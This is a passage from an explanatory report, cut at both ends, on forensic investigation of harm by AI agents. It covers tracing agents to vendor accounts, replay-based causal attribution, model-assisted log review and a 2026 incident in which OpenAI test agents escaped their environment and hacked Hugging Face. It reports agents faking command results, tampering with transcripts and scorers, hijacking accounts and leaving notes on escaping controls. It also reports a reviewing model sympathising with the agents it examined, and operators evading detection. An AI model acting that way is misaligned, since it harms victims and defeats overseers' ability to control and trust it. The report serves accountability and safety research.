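A stricter rule produces fewer false matches and more misses. Requiring all five properties on web pages cut false matches to 2.0%, but the search found only 86.3% of the marked pages. In conversations, planting nine properties and requiring six lowered false matches to 0.2% and detection to 79.0%.

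Even a small false-match rate produces many false matches when a vendor is busy. Suppose 10,000 conversations were active in the time window and one of them belongs to the agent. At a rate of 1.5%, about 150 unrelated conversations match along with the right one. At 0.2%, about 20 do, but there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the right one is missed. A second search with newly chosen properties would leave about two of the original 150 (10,000 × 0.015²), but only if the errors were independent. A complaints line, for example, might match both times because its callers are always angry. The published tests cover single searches, so nobody knows how much repeating the search would help. Until that is known, detectives can use a match on style alone as a lead but shouldn't make an arrest based on it.

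The detection rates may also be too high. The marked web pages and attack sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text. The researchers did not compare marked and unmarked text of equal length. The false-match rate for the attack exercises comes from only 150 sessions, and no vendor searched its real logs.

Operators who try to evade the search succeed to varying degrees. When an operator knew the full list of possible properties, the search found 93.9% of marked web pages, but only 71.4% of attack sessions and 19.2% of conversations. Evasion also tended to make the agent worse at its task, though the researchers measured that effect at different settings. The result for conversations is discouraging because a fraudster who talks to victims is the sort of operator the police would most like to find.

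### From an account to a person

The method can't trace an agent whose model runs on the operator's own computer, because no vendor holds a log. It also depends on the vendor being honest, and Chocron and colleagues leave colluding vendors out of their analysis. A vendor in another country may ignore the request. The police have to ask every vendor that might be involved, since the emails don't show which model wrote them.

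When the search works, it leads to an account. The account holder may be a company with 50 employees who share one login, or a reseller whose customers use its access to the model. Someone may have stolen the access key, or an outsider may have hijacked an innocent operator's agent through prompt injection. In the case of a hijacking, Chocron and colleagues still treat the operator's account as responsible for the session, but call the outsider the proximate cause. The detective has to determine whether the account holder is a suspect or a witness by ordinary means, such as payment details, login records and interviews.

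### What a police request needs

Chocron and colleagues would limit these searches to authorised bodies, record every request so that it can be audited, and have the vendor review each match through its abuse or legal process before anyone acts on it. They also want the matching threshold to reflect the consequences of a mistake. A vendor that only plans to email the account holder a warning can tolerate false matches that would be unacceptable before an arrest.

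In the United States, the request would probably need a warrant. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and responses are the contents of electronic communications under the Stored Communications Act, the federal law on police access to data that online providers hold. The government cited that Act in its application for the ChatGPT warrant. She reads this as a sign that the government agrees, but admits that the agent may just have reused a template. OpenAI's policy also requires a warrant for user content. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, will accept "appropriate legal process", which may be only a subpoena.

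OpenAI's policy creates a further obstacle because it requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", and in a signal search the police don't know which account they are looking for. The ChatGPT warrant avoided this problem by describing the text so precisely that only one account was likely to fit. Pfefferkorn mentions one specific prompt and two long responses.

She contrasts it with "reverse" warrants, which search everyone's data for a suspect instead of looking for evidence about a known one. A demand for the name of everyone who searched for a certain street address might identify an arsonist, but also party guests and delivery drivers. A search for "query HX-4471-QD" resembles the ChatGPT warrant, while a search for angry customers with certain habits of speech is much more like the demand about the street address.

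In *Chatrie v. United States*, police had used a reverse warrant to ask Google which phones were within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of a robbery, and ended up with three names. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that obtaining even a couple of hours of this location data is a search under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, but left open whether the warrant was valid. A signal search would also look for an unknown suspect in a large database, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that the ruling may affect other warrants that do this.

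Justice Jackson, who joined the majority, would have gone further and held the search unlawful, because no judge supervised Google and the police as they narrowed the list to names. A signal search narrows in a similar way, from all active sessions to ranked matches to an account holder. No court has yet required it, but a warrant could meet her objection by fixing the signal, the time window and the matching threshold in advance, and by requiring the police to return to the judge before the vendor names anyone.

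A lawyer quoted in TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* says the UK has no special rules for requesting AI conversations, so police have to rely on their general powers to obtain data.

### Testing a cause by taking it away

Once the detective has the operator and its logs, she can ask what made the agent log in to the customer's bank. Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. An examiner can sometimes test this for software by running the agent again without the suspected cause, whereas a court judging a person's act has to imagine what would have happened without it.

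Counterfactual replay tests whether a harm still occurs when one element of a recorded episode is changed. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes the standard procedure. The examiner deletes, replaces or neutralises one event, reruns everything after it, and compares the outcome with the original. Because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, the comparison needs many runs of each version. Suppose the invoicing agent takes the money in 60 of 100 reruns that include the credit controller's "whatever it takes" message, and in 5 of 100 without it. The message then raised the probability of theft by about 55 percentage points, give or take 11, which the transcript alone couldn't have shown.

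When an examiner removes something and reruns the agent, the effect she measures depends on where the rerun starts. If she deletes the message but starts after the agent has opened the attachment with the password, she measures only the message's effect from that point on. To measure its full effect, she has to start before the message arrived.

Some methods find where a failure could have been prevented, but a detective needs to know who or what was to blame. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections to a step, and treats the step as responsible if any of them turns the failed run into a successful one. This is sensible for repairing software, but as a test of blame it would implicate too many steps. If the bank had its own agent checking payments, changing its "approve" to "refuse" would also have saved the money, so the failed check would score as highly as the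 theft.

*Causal Agent Replay* avoids this problem by letting the same agent choose the step again and measuring how the range of outcomes shifts. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that *Causal Agent Replay* validates its method on only two artificial causal models.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that a replay can look reliable but be wrong. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued each one with a fixed program in place of a language model. Five copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided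 which tools would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

An examiner who reruns an episode five times and gets the same result each time may still have reproduced something that never happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring and publishing how often unedited reruns agree with the original run before drawing conclusions from edited ones. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, an exact match may be impossible, and the examiner then has to show that the outcomes are statistically close. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that divergences never changed the final result in their own test, but they didn't measure whether divergences would change how an agent running on a real model behaves.

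### When another agent would have done it anyway

Even a perfect replay can mislead when several agents could have done the same thing. Suppose the wholesaler runs three invoicing agents that share one list of debtors, and any of them will pick up a job that another has left. Agent A steals the money. When the examiner removes A and reruns the episode, B steals it. When she removes B or C instead, A still steals it. The theft happens whichever agent she removes, so under the but-for test no agent caused it, even though A committed it.

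Lawyers know this problem from cases in which two people shoot the same victim and either shot alone would have been fatal. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a drug dealer could get a longer sentence for a user's death only if the dealer's drug was a but-for cause of it. The Court did not decide whether that rule applies when the drug would have been enough to kill by itself.

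*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "attribution laundering" for deliberately spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until none of them is a but-for cause. The same situation can arise innocently, because engineers often run spare copies of a program in case one fails.

*HANSARD* proposes a design for making such systems possible to investigate. Sardianos and colleagues haven't built it, and they report no experiments with it.

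### Recording outside the agents' reach

Sardianos and colleagues assume that the suspects produce the record, so they put recorders, which they call witnesses, at five points that an agent has to pass to get anything done: calling the model, using a tool, messaging another agent, writing to memory and delegating a task. The agents can't give these recorders instructions.

Each recorder numbers its entries as well as hashing them, so if entry 4,017 follows entry 4,015, an investigator can see that one is missing. Only channels with a recorder are covered, so an agent that finds another way to act leaves no gap in the numbering. The record also includes agents' explanations of their own conduct, but under this design they can't count as evidence of cause.

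The operator has to decide much of this in advance. Before switching the system on, it would publish a signed statement of which channels it records, which it knows it doesn't, and how long it will keep the data. A court could then distinguish a record that never existed from one that has gone missing. Recorders would also continuously publish hashes of their logs. These take up little space, so operators could keep them for years, even after deleting the logs. Sardianos and colleagues consider the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping high-risk systems' logs short compared with how long intruders can stay hidden and lawsuits can last.

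The operator would save the random seeds and version numbers that any rerun needs, and would also save every tool response so that the examiner could replay the episode without sending real emails or moving real money.

### Measuring what only the group explains

One of the two ways Sardianos and colleagues deal with interchangeable agents is to stop the substitutes from stepping in. The examiner holds B and C to what they actually did that day, which was nothing, and then removes A. Now nobody steals the money, so A was a cause after all. The examiner also reports how many agents she had to hold fixed, in this case two. If she finds no cause within the limits of her search, she reports only that, because failing to find a cause doesn't clear anyone.

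The other is a single number for the whole group, the synergy residual:

ρ = (v(A) − Σv({a})) / v(A)

Here A is the full set of agents, and v is the fall in the probability of harm when the examiner removes the agents in brackets. The sum Σv({a}) adds the falls from removing each agent alone, while the others can take over its work. So ρ compares the effect of removing all the agents at once with the combined effect of removing each one separately. It can exceed 1 only if removing some agent makes the harm more likely, and it has no lower limit.

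In two invented cases, three agents commit the theft in 95% of reruns, and removing all three prevents it completely, so v(A) = 0.95.

In the shared-list case, removing any one agent lowers the probability of theft only from 95% to 93%, because the others nearly always take over. Each v({a}) is therefore 0.02, and the three add up to 0.06, so ρ = (0.95 − 0.06) / 0.95 ≈ 0.94. A value this close to 1 means that hardly any of the harm depended on a particular agent and the arrangement as a whole produced it.

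Now suppose the agents work in a chain. One finds the password, the next logs in and the last makes the payment. Removing any one of them stops the theft, so each v({a}) is 0.95 and they add up to 2.85. Then ρ = (0.95 − 2.85) / 0.95 = −2. A value this far below zero means that each agent was necessary, so stopping any one of them would have prevented the theft.

The number is useful because dividing the blame between the agents would hide whether each one was replaceable or indispensable. Sardianos and colleagues divide it using the Shapley value, which averages how much difference an agent makes over every order in which the examiner could remove the agents. The three agents are equivalent in both cases, so each gets the same share, about 0.32, in both.

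Neither result shows who is guilty, because the formula includes no information about what any person knew or intended. A ρ of 0.94 might come from a fraudster covering his tracks, or from a wholesaler that wanted its reminders to go out even when one agent crashed. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary backup arrangements have the same structure as laundering. A ρ of −2 doesn't make all three agents equally suspect either, because the last one may have received what looked like a routine payment order.

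Values near zero are even harder to interpret. If agent A acts alone while two others stand by, the individual effects are 0.95, 0 and 0, and ρ is 0. If A finds the password and either of the others can then use it, the effects might be 0.95, 0.02 and 0.02, and ρ is about −0.04. The two situations call for different investigations, yet their values are almost the same. Sardianos and colleagues say that nobody has calibrated the measure or studied how it behaves in such mixed cases. Every error in the replays also affects it, and they doubt that anyone could estimate the probabilities for a vendor's model that changes without notice.

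### Cause, responsibility and legal accountability

*HANSARD* limits what an investigator may claim according to the evidence she has.

| Level | Evidence | What it may support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from logs | Ideas to investigate |
| E1 | A sealed record from one recorder, with proof that it is unaltered and complete | A description of what the recorder captured; advice on fixing the system |
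| E2 | E1, plus replays with stated uncertainty and search limits | A claim about what caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus independent recorders under the control of different organisations | Naming the person or organisation behind the agent |

On this scale, the detective's 300,000 lines of the wholesaler's own logs are only E0, and she couldn't name anyone. Criminal courts are less demanding. Judges issue arrest warrants on probable cause, and juries convict on circumstantial evidence without any replay. The scale makes more sense as a way for expert witnesses to show how far their evidence goes than as a rule for when the police may act.

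Sardianos and colleagues also want investigators to report cause, responsibility and accountability separately. Cause is about events, such as whether the login led to the loss. Responsibility is about how much of the harm to assign to each agent. Accountability is about the people and organisations the agents acted for, and it depends on what those people and organisations could have foreseen and whether they could have intervened. The mathematics helps with cause and includes a formula for responsibility, but a study that Sardianos and colleagues cite found no formal measure that consistently matches how people assign responsibility. For accountability, they propose to supply evidence and leave the verdict to others.

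The furniture case shows why the findings can differ. The replays might show that the credit controller's message raised the probability of theft by 55 percentage points, which makes it a cause. In England, however, theft requires dishonesty, and she could hardly have meant the agent to use a password she didn't know existed. The wholesaler, which gave the agent access to old email attachments and could have withdrawn that access at any time, may owe the customer £40,000 even if nobody committed a crime.

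In the EU, a customer might have to prove the causal link, because the European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive that would have let courts presume that link in some claims about AI unless the defendant showed otherwise.

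## Using AI systems to read the records of other AI systems

An investigator who has recovered the records and knows whose agent produced them still has to read them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents under test at OpenAI left over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. At one minute each, one person would need 29 working weeks to read them. There were also about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, often many millions of tokens long. One million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

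Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they had a language model do most of the reading. They say an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible in that time without it.

### How a model-assisted review works

The detective in the furniture case has 300,000 lines of logs. Before she runs any software, she should write down what she is looking for, in terms that two people could apply and mostly agree on. "Any entry in which a person or an agent mentions the customer's banking password" is specific enough, while "anything suspicious" is too vague. The definition can change the answer a lot. Wijk and colleagues counted the agents that showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and on a narrow reading they found at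 least 20%. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used laxer criteria and also covered some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

Next, the model labels the records. It receives the definition and a batch of entries, and returns the entries that match, with a reason for each. A transcript longer than the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, has to be split into pieces. The model may mislabel an entry whose meaning depends on something in another piece.

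People then label a random sample by hand, without seeing the model's answers, and compare their labels with the model's to calculate recall, the share of relevant records that the model flagged, and precision, the share of flagged records that are relevant. If either is too low, the detective can revise the definition or the prompt and run the model again, but she needs a fresh sample to test it, because she made her changes to suit the old one.

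People then read the flagged entries in the original record. The model's summary of an entry helps them find it, but the summary isn't evidence of what happened.

The detective also keeps the prompts, the model's exact version and settings, and all its output, including the runs she rejected. In a prosecution, the defence would want to know what the police searched for and didn't find. Wijk and colleagues kept a less complete record, which is understandable in six days of research. They list several searches from their first visit and then mention "some other sweeps we no longer recall". For one later classification, they had no time to inspect what context the model had received.

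### What human review can repair

Suppose that 1% of 70,000 records matter. The model finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Irrelevant | 1,386 | 67,914 | 69,300 |
| Total | 2,016 | 67,984 | 70,000 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is only 31% (630 of 2,016), because irrelevant records outnumber relevant ones by 99 to 1. If 10% of the records had been relevant, precision would have been 83% with the same error rates. The detective can therefore learn little from a vendor's precision figure from another case unless she also knows how common relevant records were in that case (the base rate).

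Human reviewers can correct for the low precision. At a minute per record, they can read the 2,016 flagged records in about 34 hours and discard the 1,386 that don't matter, provided they judge each one themselves rather than simply accept the model's reason for flagging it.

Reviewers can't recover the 70 missed records that way, because the model didn't flag them. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged records has about a 35% chance of containing none of the 70. To bring that chance below 5%, reviewers would have to read about 2,850 unflagged records, which is more than the model flagged. Even then, they would learn that the model misses records but wouldn't find most of the 70.

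The hand-labelled sample has the same weakness. A random sample of 1,000 records would contain about ten relevant ones. If the model finds nine of the ten, its true recall could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The detective needs a much larger sample, or one that deliberately includes more of the records likely to matter, with the figures weighted to correct for that.

She can also make the model less strict. Suppose a looser prompt finds 97% of the relevant records but wrongly flags 8% of the others. The model then misses 21 relevant records instead of 70, but the reviewers have to read 6,223 records instead of 2,016. That is about 70 more hours of work to find 49 more relevant records. The extra work is probably worth it in a murder case, and it is also worth it in the furniture case if one of the 70 records would have cleared the credit controller.

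### How METR, Redwood and OpenAI checked the readings

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as their main reader. They ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people, deleting messages or trying to warn a human. For each piece of transcript, Sol listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent running on Sol then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up some of the transcripts and wrote a report. The human researchers read messages and selected passages themselves, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers say they deferred to the agents to a substantial extent because they had to. They estimate that the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

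Their best check tested whether they had the right transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and had an agent look for the moment when another agent wrote each one. In the final set of transcripts, it found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author of six more, but couldn't trace the remaining one.

In an earlier round of the same test, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack on Hugging Face to a transcript from that search. It then searched more thoroughly and traced six, so the first search had missed half of the traceable messages, and more than half of the sample still had no matching transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on around 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and provided the larger set.

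The researchers tested their reconstructed timeline in a similar way. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They then hid each known time in turn and predicted it from the others. Over about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so this test is a weak check on parts of a transcript where they are sparse. But OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

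The searches for behaviour were harder to check because no answer key existed. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which the researchers judged three to six to be genuine. Ten hits are few enough to read in full, but the researchers couldn't do that for hundreds of hits spread over transcripts that make little sense without their context, so they relied on spot checks for those.

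OpenAI staff told Wijk and colleagues that they were still running monitoring systems over the transcripts to detect severe deception and had found nothing notable so far. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to its technical report on the incident.

### What the reading model got wrong

Some of the errors were ordinary mistakes with data. One agent left out a large amount of data when it drafted a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

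An early search for deception missed that agents had learned to fake the recorded results of their own commands. Once the researchers knew about the faking, they searched for it specifically and found at least 96 transcripts with faked results, but this search still missed the faking by the agent that had founded the message board. The model also could not reliably tell tampering with transcripts from tampering with the scorer, so the researchers merged the two categories.

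More subtly, Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a title that made it look like a routine diagnostic. Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers asked a second Sol agent to review the episode, and its assessment was even less accurate. It replied that the first write-up might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved it.

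This kind of error is dangerous in a criminal investigation because every fact in the summary can be correct. A reviewer who checks whether the agent proposed the change, on that date and under that title, will find that it did. She has to read the passage itself to see that the summary is misleading.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. This is their judgement, since no human team has read the same transcripts, but they spent six days correcting the model's work. They also found that better prompts reduced some of the errors.

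### Tests on forensic tasks

Benchmarks offer a more controlled comparison, though they cover different work. *DFIR-Metric* (Cherif and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on digital forensics and incident response in three parts: 700 multiple-choice questions from professional certifications and official documents, 150 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and 500 disk and memory cases based on a US government programme for testing forensic tools. The paper evaluates 14 models, running each several times to measure consistency as well as accuracy. It also introduces a score for partial understanding, because accuracy alone can't distinguish between models on tasks where they get almost nothing right.

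The benchmark's design is more useful to a detective than its rankings, because newer models have replaced the ones it ranked. A model that could pass a certification exam may still fail at casework, since knowing the textbook and analysing a disk are different skills. None of the benchmark's three parts tests whether a model can read a million tokens of another agent's reasoning and explain what that agent was doing. For that task, a hand-labelled sample from the case is better evidence than any published score.

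### When commercial models block the evidence

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's responders first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading models from commercial vendors. This meant sending the vendors large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code. The vendors' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

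The disclosure doesn't name the models, but PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* quotes a later write-up in which Hugging Face identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work, and Hugging Face complained that their safeguards didn't distinguish between analyzing an exploit and launching one.

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. They ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, without a vendor's filter. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It also deciphered most of the agent's encrypted payloads, according to the technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days,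 but its disclosure doesn't give an error rate.

Wijk and colleagues ran into the same kind of safeguard at OpenAI, which then gave them access to Sol with the cyber filters switched off. They call this access crucial to their work. It depended on the vendor's cooperation, which the detective can't count on when the vendor is a possible suspect or has never heard of her.

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model that runs on their own computers vetted before an incident happens. It adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives the same advice and warns that a procedure for requesting exceptions is no substitute for a model that has already been tested. Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that give vetted defenders access with fewer restrictions, but PromptArmor, which sells software for monitoring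 AI suppliers, points out that these often exclude the newest models. Anthropic's programme covers Opus and Sonnet but not Fable 5, and security teams have reported being blocked even on models with relaxed safeguards.

A police force would probably have similar trouble with other crimes, since a fraud file is full of phishing emails and a terrorism file may contain instructions for making bombs. The easiest precaution is to run a closed case through the model first and count what it refuses. If the software skips blocked records, refusals can lower recall without anyone noticing, so the software should list every record the model did not read.

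### How independent the examining model can be

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and the rest on an unreleased OpenAI model. Wijk and colleagues say they couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to them. It had already cooperated with other agents in activity it recognised as out of bounds, and they feared that reading about this might make it more likely to side with those agents. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident they would have noticed if Sol had lied.

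One of the investigators wrote in a post on X, archived by The Code, that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the models they used. The errors they found look more like carelessness and excessive sympathy than a cover-up. That difference may not matter much to a court, because a model that makes its own vendor's agents look better is a problem whatever the reason.

Besides influencing the choice of model, OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and stand by their findings. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But they also say they were aware that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. A detective with a warrant is in a stronger position because she doesn't need an invitation.

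Another company's model can read the same records to catch what the first model missed. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. In the example of 70,000 records, suppose the second model also has 90% recall, and reviewers read everything that either model flags. If the models' errors are independent, together they miss only seven relevant records instead of 70, and the reviewers have to read about 3,400 flagged records. If the second model misses the same records as the first, the number missed is still 70.

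Real models fall in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were not forensic tasks, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to criminal investigations, but if two models agree about the credit controller, their answers shouldn't count as two independent findings. The detective can measure the overlap in her own case by counting the relevant records in the hand-labelled sample that both models missed.

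Using a model hosted by another company also means sending that company the evidence. Hugging Face's log referred to live credentials, and the company kept them in-house by running GLM-5.2 there. A police file may hold a victim's medical records or a suspect's messages to a lawyer. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic offers Fable 5 only if it can log the interactions and have people review them, a condition many organisations couldn't accept for such material.

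A police force that runs a model on its own computers keeps the evidence in its own hands and can save the exact version for the defence to test. The model may read the records less well, and SANS concedes that the leading commercial models are usually the best, though it argues that a local one sometimes makes more sense. For most criminal cases the local model seems the better default. Investigators can find its weaknesses by testing it on a hand-labelled sample, and can make up for some of them by reading more of the records themselves, but they can't take evidence back once they have sent it elsewhere.

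Even the best investigator, human or AI, can't make up for records it isn't given. Hugging Face had logs of what the agents did, and inferred that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

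## How the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was investigated

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the fullest public example so far of an investigation into harm by AI agents. OpenAI supplied the models and ran the agents, so it held most of the evidence. Yet Hugging Face discovered the break-in, contained it and called the FBI before learning from OpenAI whose agents were responsible. Police have played almost no visible part since then. Most of what the public knows came from the two companies, researchers invited by OpenAI, and outsiders who investigated independently. State attorneys general became involved later, with civil powers.

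### Who held the evidence, and when

Most of the July dates below come from a 24 July Reuters report by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, which relied heavily on unnamed people familiar with the investigation. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when the reporters asked her to describe them. The warnings between May and July are allegations from California's later complaint, as described in Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*.

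| Date (2026) | Event | Who held the evidence | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents use two hijacked Hugging Face accounts to send oddly formatted files to its servers | Both companies, in their own records | The public, which got the full account only in September |
| 26 May to 4 July | Alleged warnings at OpenAI: an agent on the internet, an alert from a monitoring tool, a service outage | OpenAI | Hugging Face and the authorities |
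| About 9 July | An agent tries to leave its test environment | OpenAI, in logs that its staff examined more than a week later | Hugging Face |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face had the traces on its servers; OpenAI had the agents' commands and reasoning | Neither company had the other's half |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent system has hacked it | Hugging Face | Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were |
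| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff find signs of the escape in internal logs | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| About 20 July | The companies communicate about the attack for the first time; Hugging Face has already called the FBI | Each company, in part | The public |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible | OpenAI | Everyone else, apart from what OpenAI chose to publish |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report; METR and Redwood researchers publish their own | OpenAI, and the outside researchers during their visits | Everyone else, who had only the published versions |

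Two of Satter and colleagues' sources said OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. The reporters couldn't establish why OpenAI's staff then searched the logs. If the post prompted the search, the attribution depended on OpenAI recognising its own agent's activity in the victim's account. If OpenAI hadn't recognised it, the FBI would have had traces from Hugging Face's servers but no operator to question. No agreed procedure existed for asking every vendor to search its sessions, and Chocron and colleagues want to fill that gap.

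OpenAI had the best possible access to the evidence but didn't know there was anything to find. According to four people familiar with its practices, it often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. A detective could therefore be wrong to assume that an operator knows what its agents did, even if the operator built the model.

### What outsiders found afterwards

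The August reports didn't establish how far back the activity went. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found in September that the agents had probed Hugging Face on 13 May. OpenAI's technical report had disclosed part of this, that the agents had stolen a user's credential to reach a biology-related file. Researchers who reviewed the new evidence thought the agents had also tried to map Hugging Face's network for a way in, but stressed that there was no evidence of a breach at that stage.

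Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching this in May could have prevented the attack in July. That is plausible but can't be tested. OpenAI has conceded the weaker point that, with hindsight, "some early signals" should have triggered an earlier response.

The attribution to OpenAI was based partly on similarities in behaviour. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said the account hijacking and probing matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". Such a match would be weak evidence if OpenAI had denied involvement, but the company's statements supported it. OpenAI said it had disclosed the May event and had privately notified Hugging Face about the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller flagged.

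Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees also learned their AI was responsible for activity involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found it. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The company still has to notice an incident before the framework can help.

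### From a preservation letter to a subpoena

None of these investigators could force OpenAI to hand anything over. A state attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state, sometimes can, and can also sue businesses for breaking consumer law.

In early August, fifteen state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve every record of the incident. Stan (2026) reported in *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* that the demand covered any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls. People familiar with the matter had told Satter and colleagues that such notes existed, but the reporters couldn't establish whether the notes came from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, 2026), Dave Sunday,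 one of the fifteen, described the letter as a demand for transparency and accountability.

A preservation letter puts the company on notice that a lawsuit may follow, so that a court can later penalise it for destroying records, but it doesn't give the senders access to those records. The letter went out about three weeks after the attack ended, and the agents' working memory and other short-lived records may already have been lost by then.

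California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he described it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the incident and the steps it had taken, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

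The state says it got very little. Clubic reports its allegation that OpenAI first sent a 14-page letter with no documents attached, then some already public material and redacted correspondence. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint, which describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so.

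Outsiders can't judge that dispute without seeing the correspondence. But NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* notes that the complaint draws on OpenAI's disclosures. Researchers invited by OpenAI had read its transcripts, yet in November a state with a subpoena was still complaining that it couldn't get detailed answers. An American company can't withhold documents by claiming they would incriminate it, but its lawyers can object to the scope of a demand, and arguing about that takes time.

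### California's complaint

Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters. The defendants are OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for people or companies that the state may name later.

California's complaint against OpenAI makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation.

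The other claim is public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights of a community or a considerable number of people. Nuisance law developed to deal with problems like blocked roads, and American states have since used it against makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results. The attack directly harmed one company and some of its users, so the state also has to rely on wider disruption and the risk to everyone else, and it mentions possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. A judge may be reluctant to treat an attack that hasn't happened as a nuisance, and this looks like the harder of the two claims to prove.

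The allegations differ a good deal in how much support they have outside the complaint.

| Allegation | Public support | OpenAI's position |
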